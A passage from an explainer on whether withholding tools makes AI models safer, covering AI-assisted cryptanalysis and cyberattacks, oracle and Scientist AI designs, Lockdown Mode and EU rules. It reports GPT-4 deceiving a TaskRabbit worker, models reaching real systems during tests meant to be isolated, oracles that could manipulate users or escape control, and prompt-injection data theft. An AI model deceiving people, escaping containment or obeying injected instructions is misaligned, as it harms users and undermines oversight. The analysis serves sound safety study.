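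To hire such a worker, a model must be able to send messages and make payments. Without these tools, it can write the job advertisement, but someone else has to post it and pay the worker. The marketplace can also intervene. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for spotting suspicious listings. The rules flagged 51 abusive listings and one harmless one, but they were tested on the listings Mehta and Deshkumar had studied while writing them. They would probably do worse on new listings, especially if customers learned to avoid suspicious wording.

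A model needs no tools to deceive someone who is already talking to it. A chatbot could give its user a false reason to do something, and the persuasion experiments suggest that some users would do it if it required little of them. This risk remains even for a system designed only to answer questions. Deceiving a stranger requires a way to message them, as in the case of the TaskRabbit worker, who was both paid and deceived.

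Removing access to messaging and payment therefore keeps a model from recruiting strangers by itself, but a willing user can still recruit them on its behalf, as the researcher did for GPT-4. This is practical for one worker but not for hundreds, and running a model's code by hand has the same limit.

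## Computer security: finding flaws and acting on them

An attack on a computer system doesn't require a body, because the target is digital. A model with the right tools can carry out the whole attack without hiring anyone. The missing-body argument would apply only if a model needed a body to learn to program. Even LeCun accepts that language models program well, so any protection has to come from withholding tools.

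An attacker has to find a flaw, confirm it by running code, and then use it against a live system. Suppose a bank relies on widely used login software. The attacker finds a flaw by reading the software's code and reasoning about it, then confirms the flaw by trying it on a copy, which can run on their own computer. They need a connection to the bank only when they use the flaw. A developer can therefore give a model a code interpreter but no network connection, and hope that it can study attacks without carrying them out.

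### A signature scheme weakened in 60 hours

A digital signature scheme lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break most of the schemes now in use, so the US government has been collecting candidate replacements. One candidate, HAWK, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had developed in about 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

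HAWK's security depends on a mathematical problem that is supposed to be very hard to solve. Earlier research had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the problem would allow a faster attack, but not whether an attacker could find such a symmetry in HAWK. Mythos Preview found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended, which would remove much of the scheme's appeal.

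Several copies of the model worked together in a sandbox, a closed environment with Python, mathematical software and published research. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. He or she mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas.

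Anthropic did not repeat the work without the code interpreter, so the experiment doesn't show whether a text-only model would have found the symmetry. The model relied on calculations as well as reasoning during the search.

### Checking an attack by running it

The HAWK attack was easy to confirm because the program runs from start to finish and either recovers the secret key or doesn't. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the smallest version is expected to take about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

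Anthropic's second result was much harder to check. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) protects a large share of the world's private data by scrambling it in repeated rounds. Cryptographers study weaker versions with fewer rounds to learn how secure the full version is. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack of its type on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The full version has ten rounds, so the result doesn't threaten it. Even the improved attack is far from practical to run, so people had to check the argument step by step. The model developed the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

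The researchers contributed few ideas to the AES attack. At first the model would not work on the problem, and wrote that people had studied AES too thoroughly for an improvement to be possible. A researcher told it to look for genuinely new ideas and later sent a few messages of encouragement. Anthropic published the model's written reasoning from the session that produced the main idea. In it, the model reviewed the work of earlier copies, proposed and rejected several ideas, reached the one that worked, and only then tested it by calculation. This suggests that a model can come up with such an idea by reasoning in text, although the earlier work it reviewed included experiments.

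The table compares what it took to produce and confirm four results, including a factoring record and an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices.

| Result | Time and cost to produce | How people can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the smallest version of HAWK | About 60 hours and $100,000 | Run it for about four hours on a large server |
| Attack on seven-round AES | About a week and $100,000 | Check the argument, which took two people nearly a month |
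| Attack on 13-round LEA | Not published | Run it for under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Factors of RSA-896 | Ten days and about 30 GPU-years | Multiply two numbers |

A person who can run an attack can tell whether it works without understanding it. This is an important difference from biology, where novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues could follow bad advice for days before an experiment failed, and might never learn which step was wrong. A program that fails usually does so within hours, and often produces an error message that the user can send back to the model.

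Withholding a code interpreter from a model would therefore not stop a willing user from checking that a finished attack works, because that takes only a few runs. It would do more to slow the search for an attack, which can take a long series of experiments. As in the BenchCAD test, a model loses the most when it would otherwise improve its work by trying it out.

### Factoring records and computing power

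RSA, one of the most widely used encryption systems, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. Anyone who finds them can read the messages. In 1991, the company behind RSA published a list of such large numbers as a challenge. The record in 2020 was RSA-250, which has 829 bits (binary digits). Hall (2026), in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, writes that factoring it reportedly took several months and thousands of computers.

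People broke this record twice in September 2026. On 3 September, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor the 896-bit RSA-896. The day after Lu's announcement, Hall reported that Lu had apparently not used AI, but mentioned conflicting claims about Cognition's agent, Devin. Later accounts, including Ivezic's and Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credit AI agents with helping.

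The agents' contribution was mainly engineering. They adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers also use to train AI, and ran it on otherwise idle machines. In *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Eisele (2026) reports that factoring RSA-896 took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the equivalent of about 1,100 GPUs running the whole time.

No language model could do that much arithmetic by writing text. A text-only Claude could have written the adapted software, and Weis could have run each version and reported its speed, but Weis would still have needed the GPUs.

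Withholding computing power is therefore a separate safeguard. A model with a code interpreter on one small server can test a program but can't factor a number of this size. This safeguard works well against most individuals, but not against large companies or governments. According to Ivezic, Weis said that 1024-bit keys, which some older systems still use, are now vulnerable to many organisations with data centres full of GPUs. Ordinary computers still can't break 2048-bit keys.

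Better methods also reduce the computing power an attacker needs. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the company's agents, working with cryptographers, found methods that use less computing power to forge signatures made with 1024-bit keys and to factor the keys.

### A product that fits in a message

Finding and confirming a weakness produce only information. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the answer to the RSA-896 challenge, two 135-digit numbers, on a web page. The HAWK attack is a paper and a program. All of this can pass through any channel that carries text, including a chat window. Mythos Preview's sandbox could prevent it from attacking other computers, but it couldn't keep the HAWK attack secret from the researchers, who had asked for it.

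Developers already treat some of this information as dangerous in itself. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to replace their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

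Knowing about a weakness is not always enough to exploit it. In November, Anthropic shared other results about the mathematics behind several of the new quantum-resistant standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, explains that the main attack would need a large quantum computer. Nobody has built one, so nobody can use the attack at present, whatever tools a model has. Against the current standards, the attack would also take vastly more computation than the best attacks already known.

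With ordinary software, the gap between knowing about a flaw and exploiting it can be much smaller. In 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 publicly known flaws. It exploited 87% of them when given a written description of each, and 7% without one. The agent's other tools were the same in both cases, so the difference came from text that a person or another model could have supplied. GPT-4 is now a very old model, and newer ones depend less on such help. But the experiment suggests that a text-only model that finds a flaw and describes it well may already have done the hardest part of an attack.

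### Security tests with more and fewer tools

Developers usually test models on security tasks with tools attached, because they want to know the worst that a model could do, so there are few direct comparisons between models with and without tools. One of the clearest is Project Naptime, in which Google researchers repeated Meta's tests in 2024 with tools added. Meta had shown models short programs with planted flaws and asked for an input that would trigger each flaw. In Meta's tests, the models could only read and write text. In Google's, they could also browse the code, run Python programs and use a debugger, which shows what a program is doing as it runs.

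The highest score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on a common type of memory error, and from 0.24 to 0.76 on more advanced ones. These errors depend on exact positions in a computer's memory, which a debugger can show but a text-only model has to work out. The Google researchers also gave models repeated attempts, so the tools explain only part of the improvement. The programs were short enough that a current model might do much better without tools, but it would have far more chances to make small mistakes on large programs.

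In 2025, Brian Singer and colleagues studied how much the type of tool matters. They asked models to attack ten simulated networks, each with many computers. Models that had to type every command themselves often got the details wrong. The researchers added a program that turned broader instructions into correct commands. With this program, even smaller models fully succeeded in five of the ten networks, while larger models without it did not fully succeed in any. In robotics, a ready-made controller made up for poor dexterity in a similar way.

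Both studies used models that are now far behind the best. On 1 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two models had solved the hardest simulated network built by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI systems. The institute had not planted a flaw in the network for the models to find. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" in its blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

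A text-only model cannot carry out such a test, or most projects on the Remote Labor Index, unless a person types its commands. How much protection this limit gives in practice depends on how easily attackers can connect the model to a computer.

### Automated attacks on live systems

For much of 2026, AI clearly increased the number of software flaws found, but its effect on the number of attacks was much less clear. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that Linux's developers had fixed more than a thousand in its core software in one month. Experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

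Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two reports are compatible, because attacks can increase noticeably and still remain far fewer than newly found flaws. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks in every corner of the world* (Otto, 2026) reports similar warnings from agencies in the United States, Switzerland, Italy and Germany.

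The attackers use what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, which connect a model directly to its target. Security professionals originally developed these harnesses to test their clients' defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the NCSC's account that, compared with people working without them, the frameworks are faster, search more exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run on a large scale.

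The NCSC found that every weakness the frameworks exploited in these attacks was already familiar, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly all of them. The frameworks create a lot of unusual activity, which makes them easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier.

Attackers using AI can still do a great deal of harm without any new technique, because AI can make attacks fast and cheap. An organisation with an old, forgotten weakness may have been safe for years because nobody thought it worth the time to look. If a search costs almost nothing, an attacker can check every organisation and keep trying. In CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the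 target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how. The agent found and exploited a common type of flaw within 90 minutes.

An attacker who copied commands by hand between a chatbot and the target would lose most of these advantages and could attack only a few targets at once. Withholding tools would therefore prevent much of what the NCSC describes, if attackers had no other way to get tools.

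But the model only needs to produce text, because the framework passes on its commands. Attackers don't have to write that program themselves, since they can run a ready-made framework on their own computers. The NCSC reports that attackers combine these frameworks with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to other companies' models. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor how attackers use it. According to Loui, many attackers use older models, including ones from DeepSeek, because their safeguards are easy to overcome.

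Developers have more control over models they run on their own servers. They can look for patterns of commands that suggest an attack and close the accounts involved. But this restricts who uses a model and for what purpose, and it doesn't depend on whether the developer has supplied tools.

Network access also matters when nobody intends an attack, because developers testing a model's hacking ability need to keep it away from real targets. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems in the summer of 2026 during security tests that were meant to be isolated. Someone therefore has to check whether a model that is said to have no network access is actually isolated.

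## Designs that answer questions but do not act

In most of the cases so far, developers built a model to use tools and then tested or sold it without some of them. Some researchers have instead proposed systems that would only answer questions. These designs apply the missing-tools argument, and some would give the system neither goals nor tools.

### Oracles and tool AI

An oracle AI acts in the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

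The builders of an oracle let it affect the world only through its answers. This doesn't make it less intelligent, and it may have goals of its own, so its safety depends on that restriction.

Bostrom discussed oracles further in *Superintelligence* (2014), which the pseudonymous writer Gwern summarises in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An oracle is easy to isolate, and people can easily check some of its answers. For example, anyone can check the factors of RSA-896 by multiplying them. When checking takes a lot of work, people can verify a random sample. A sample would expose an oracle that is often wrong, but probably not one that gives a false answer only when it matters most.

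An oracle with a goal could be dangerous even if the goal is just to answer correctly. It might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or change the world to make it more predictable. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares this to a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose at the World Cup and deliberately plays badly. An oracle could make its predictions come true using only its answers. If it forecast that a bank would fail, customers might withdraw their money and cause the failure.

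Even an oracle without these faults would serve whoever controls it, including someone who wants to cause harm.

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI", which would have no goals. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Tools and agents both work out which action would best achieve some aim, but an agent carries it out, while a tool only shows it to the user, who can reject it. Karnofsky argued that such a tool has no reason to trick anyone.

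Armstrong replies in *Tools want to become agents* that the best plan may be to use the AI as an agent. Suppose a company asks a tool AI how to increase profits. The AI may be the company's most capable resource, so the best plan could be to put it in charge of operations. The AI could recommend this without wanting control. The company could refuse, but it would give up some profit.

### Scientist AI

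Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, leads the most developed attempt to build a system without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues divide agency into affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. They claim that a system needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most such dangers. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals, and its only actions would be to calculate probabilities. Restricting both goals and affordances would give some protection if one restriction failed. They would still make the system as intelligent as they could.

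The design therefore relies partly on a limit on effect and partly on the system having no motive to cause harm. A missing motive affects what the system would try to do, so it is separate from limits on learning, performance and effect, which restrict what the system can do.

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the system. The system's central component, the Predictor, estimates how likely a statement is to be true. In one of LawZero's examples, the Predictor gives a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

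*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how training is meant to prevent goals from developing. Ordinary language models learn to imitate text, and since people write in pursuit of goals, the models may learn to imitate those goals too. The Scientist AI's training data would instead record most text as something that someone said. If a web page stated that a drug was safe, the data would record that a particular author claimed this on a particular date, and the Predictor would have to judge whether the claim was true. The data would treat only direct measurements, the results of running programs and proven mathematics as facts.

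Training would also never reward the Predictor for what happens after people read its answers. It would learn from a fixed set of data, so making a forecast come true would not increase its reward. It could still predict the effects of its own answers if someone asked.

The Predictor would also check its own answers for potential harm before releasing them. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they will, and a 30% chance that releasing this answer will cause harm. Because that risk is too high, the system returns "noprediction" instead of a number.

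In the 2026 paper, this check compares the risk of harm when the system answers and when it stays silent. It measures the difference in log-odds, which is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for an event with probability *p*. On this scale, a rise from one in a million to two in a million counts about as much as a rise from 1% to 2%, so the check can respond to small increases in the risk of a catastrophe.

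### How likely training is to go wrong

Bengio and colleagues also try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. They call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, even after this check, would raise the risk of a specified harm above a limit set by the designers. They group possible Predictors by loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the ideal ones, and prove that

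probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in any group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines once one assumes that *C* exists, so the argument depends on *C* and *R* both being small. Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards a Predictor for causing harm, and *R* to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, they imagine a mental-health chatbot that can harm people only if the Predictor wrongly approves 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

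They say that this calculation is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Errors with a common cause could make *R* far larger. For example, a Predictor that had learned the false rule that flattery is harmless might make all 10,000 errors. If 1% of the Predictors in a group had learned that rule, the share would be at least 1%. Nobody can currently calculate *R* or *C* directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors could show that an estimate of *R* is too low, but failing to find them would not prove that the estimate is right.

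The argument also covers only harm that comes from the Predictor itself, not isolated mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build around it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that someone could use a Scientist AI to design a biological weapon or write propaganda. A user could also turn it into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly queries it about what an agent would do to achieve some goal and carries out each answer.

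Restricting answers to probabilities doesn't remove this problem. A person with 1,000 possible recipes for a toxin could ask about each one and try the most promising. To prevent that, the system would have to recognise the danger and withhold its answers.

LawZero has not yet shown a working product. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for converting ordinary text into the special training data, but no finished method. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027. The first use will be to check the actions of other companies' AI systems. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the organisation's current research concerns versions that can act. LawZero wants to build AI without agency, but expects to use it alongside agents.

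### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI already offers a much narrower restriction. *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that reduces the risk of data theft through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a model will read, such as a web page or a file. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to compare a confidential contract with terms published on a website. An attacker might have hidden instructions on the site for the model to send them the contract, perhaps by opening a web address that contains parts of it.

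Lockdown Mode makes that last step harder. In this mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages and can't fetch images from the web or download files for analysis. OpenAI also disables agent mode and a research feature that relies heavily on browsing. Users can still upload files and generate images.

The setting limits the model's effects, and it can work well because the one harm it targets, data theft, requires one kind of channel. A thief gains nothing unless the data leaves the conversation, and the user, as the intended victim, has no reason to pass it on. By contrast, a user who wants to make a weapon or attack a company can carry the model's answer wherever it is needed.

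This protection limits performance, since search results may be out of date or missing. For someone handling medical records or a confidential contract, that may be a minor drawback.

Lockdown Mode doesn't stop the model from reading hidden instructions, which can still make its answers wrong. OpenAI does not guarantee that the mode will prevent every data theft. Users with personal accounts can switch it off for a single chat. It does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming product. In workplaces, administrators choose which connected apps to allow. OpenAI advises against letting the model write to an app if an attacker might see the result. Data is less likely to escape when the model only reads from a trusted app, but reading can give the model more secrets to leak.

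### People act on useful answers

Lockdown Mode can be useful without sending anything out because its user wants private help with documents. Most people who build an oracle, however, will want its answers to change the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise this objection in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that burying the computers in concrete would make an AI "safe, but useless". But if the AI may talk to one person, Alice, she might use its advice to build a technology nobody else could design. She would then have to do many things she does not understand, so she would become the AI's arms and legs. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the AI does not have to manipulate her, because she is only using it as intended.

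The objection is strongest when people can't check an answer without relying on the AI. If an AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a separate program could check every line, so mathematicians could use the proof safely even if they distrusted the AI. But no one can check the effects of a drug or a new machine so completely. An oracle that answered only questions with checkable answers would be useful to mathematicians, but it would disappoint developers who hope to cure diseases.

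Karnofsky answers that a person can inspect a recommendation before acting on it. Gwern doubts that this will happen reliably. People check less carefully as they come to trust a system, and a summary may leave out a plan's main disadvantage. A tool can also cause harm even when each user's decision seems reasonable. Google Maps doesn't control any cars, but if it sends thousands of drivers down the same side street, it can make traffic worse for everyone.

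Despite these objections, an oracle is less dangerous than an agent. Alice works only at human speed, may notice that something is wrong, and can refuse to continue. Each of these limits the harm if Alice is cautious and the harm requires many steps. The limits are much weaker if she shares the AI's harmful aim, or if one answer is enough to cause harm.

### Competition to add tools

Even if withholding tools makes a system safer, developers may be unwilling to do it. Gwern argues that agents have an economic advantage because they save the time people spend approving and carrying out a model's suggestions. Suppose a model takes an hour to plan a task and a person takes another hour to check and carry out the plan. If the model becomes 60 times faster, the whole job still takes 61 minutes. Companies therefore gain more by removing the person as models get faster.

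Gwern also argues that people may eventually contribute more errors than they correct. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, strong players at first used the programs to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes such as clicking on the wrong square were increasingly deciding games.

The spread of personal agents in 2026 supports the economic argument. In September, OpenAI launched Dots, agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Fortune reported that on 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. In October, CNA reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half. The number of accounts doesn't show how much people use the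 agent or how much they let it do, but the companies are competing to sell models with more tools.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode lets customers remove tools, which shows that competition doesn't always favour products with more of them. People who handle sensitive data may prefer a less capable product. But they want it to prevent leaks, and may still want agents for other work.

Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to try next. It can also decide not to act, so given enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. If this is right, developers who don't let their systems act during training will build worse systems, even for answering questions.

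One reply is that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a fixed body of data, and that developers can later add the ability to act. Claude Fable 5.1 scored only slightly higher on Humanity's Last Exam with tools than without them, which fits this view. But the model had learned to use tools in training, so its scores don't show how well a model that had never acted would do.

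Scientist AI would be a better test, because its training excludes rewards for real-world results. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can use probabilities to choose informative experiments without being an agent. If a Scientist AI matched the best agents at research, that would be strong evidence against Gwern's second argument. Nobody can make the comparison until LawZero has a working system.

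Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers no longer try to isolate their systems. They say companies connect models to the internet, let them run code and give them access to email because this makes the models more profitable. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, they add that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whatever their developers intend.

This fairly describes most commercial products, but not everything developers do. Developers rarely make isolation a permanent condition of using their best models, but they still use it for particular experiments. Anthropic ran the HAWK research in a closed environment, and companies also try to isolate models during security tests, though not always successfully.

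### Open weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can decide which tools to connect and can change its mind later. If it publishes the weights, whoever downloads them makes that decision. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that small groups tend to connect new models to every tool they can, as soon as they can. Connecting tools costs very little compared with training the model.

Publishing the weights therefore removes a limit on effect almost immediately. A limit on learning lasts longer, because a person who downloads a model that lacks an ability has to train it further to add that ability, and may need data and computing power that are hard to get. A developer who plans to publish a model would make it safer by keeping dangerous knowledge out of its training than by leaving out a browser.

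The same problem would affect a published Scientist AI. Someone with its weights could remove the check on its answers, build an agent around it or train it to pursue a goal. The safety argument applies to the Predictor that LawZero trains, used with that check in place, so it would not cover an altered copy.

Open weights also limit what other developers can achieve by withholding tools. Suppose a company offers its best model only as a chatbot, and a freely downloadable model matches it six months later. An attacker could run the downloadable model with any tools they liked. The company's restriction would have delayed that attacker by at most six months, or less if an older model with tools was already good enough. The delay could still help if defenders used it to fix software or prepare in other ways.

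### How EU rules treat tools

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as testing the models and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes a model has the powerful capabilities that create this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. This presumption applies whether or not the model has tools, so a developer can't avoid it by selling a large model as a text-only chatbot.

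The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, after considering the criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces. The first criteria are the number of weights, the training data and the amount of computing power. Point (e) covers the model's abilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use. *Recital 111*, which explains the purpose of these decisions, also lists "the tools it has access to". In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

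A smaller model can therefore fall under the stricter rules because it has access to tools, and a large model is not automatically exempt if it has none. This fits the evidence that a text-only model can be dangerous and that tools can make a weaker model more dangerous. The criterion is harder to apply to a downloadable model, because users may add different tools from the ones its developer supplies.

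The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives providers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It treats access to tools as one of the affordances that can create systemic risk. Under the code, providers should test models with tools like those the models are expected to have in use. A developer who tested only the text-only version of a model intended for use as an agent would not be testing the system that people will use.

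Neither Annex XIII nor the code lists tools that a dangerous model is forbidden to have. Stix and colleagues argue that affordances are a practical place to intervene because people can assess and restrict them now. A regulator could also restrict permissions, for instance by letting a model read a hospital's records but not change them. Both the hospital and the company running the model could enforce such a rule. For a model that anyone can download, the rule would have to bind everyone who runs a copy.
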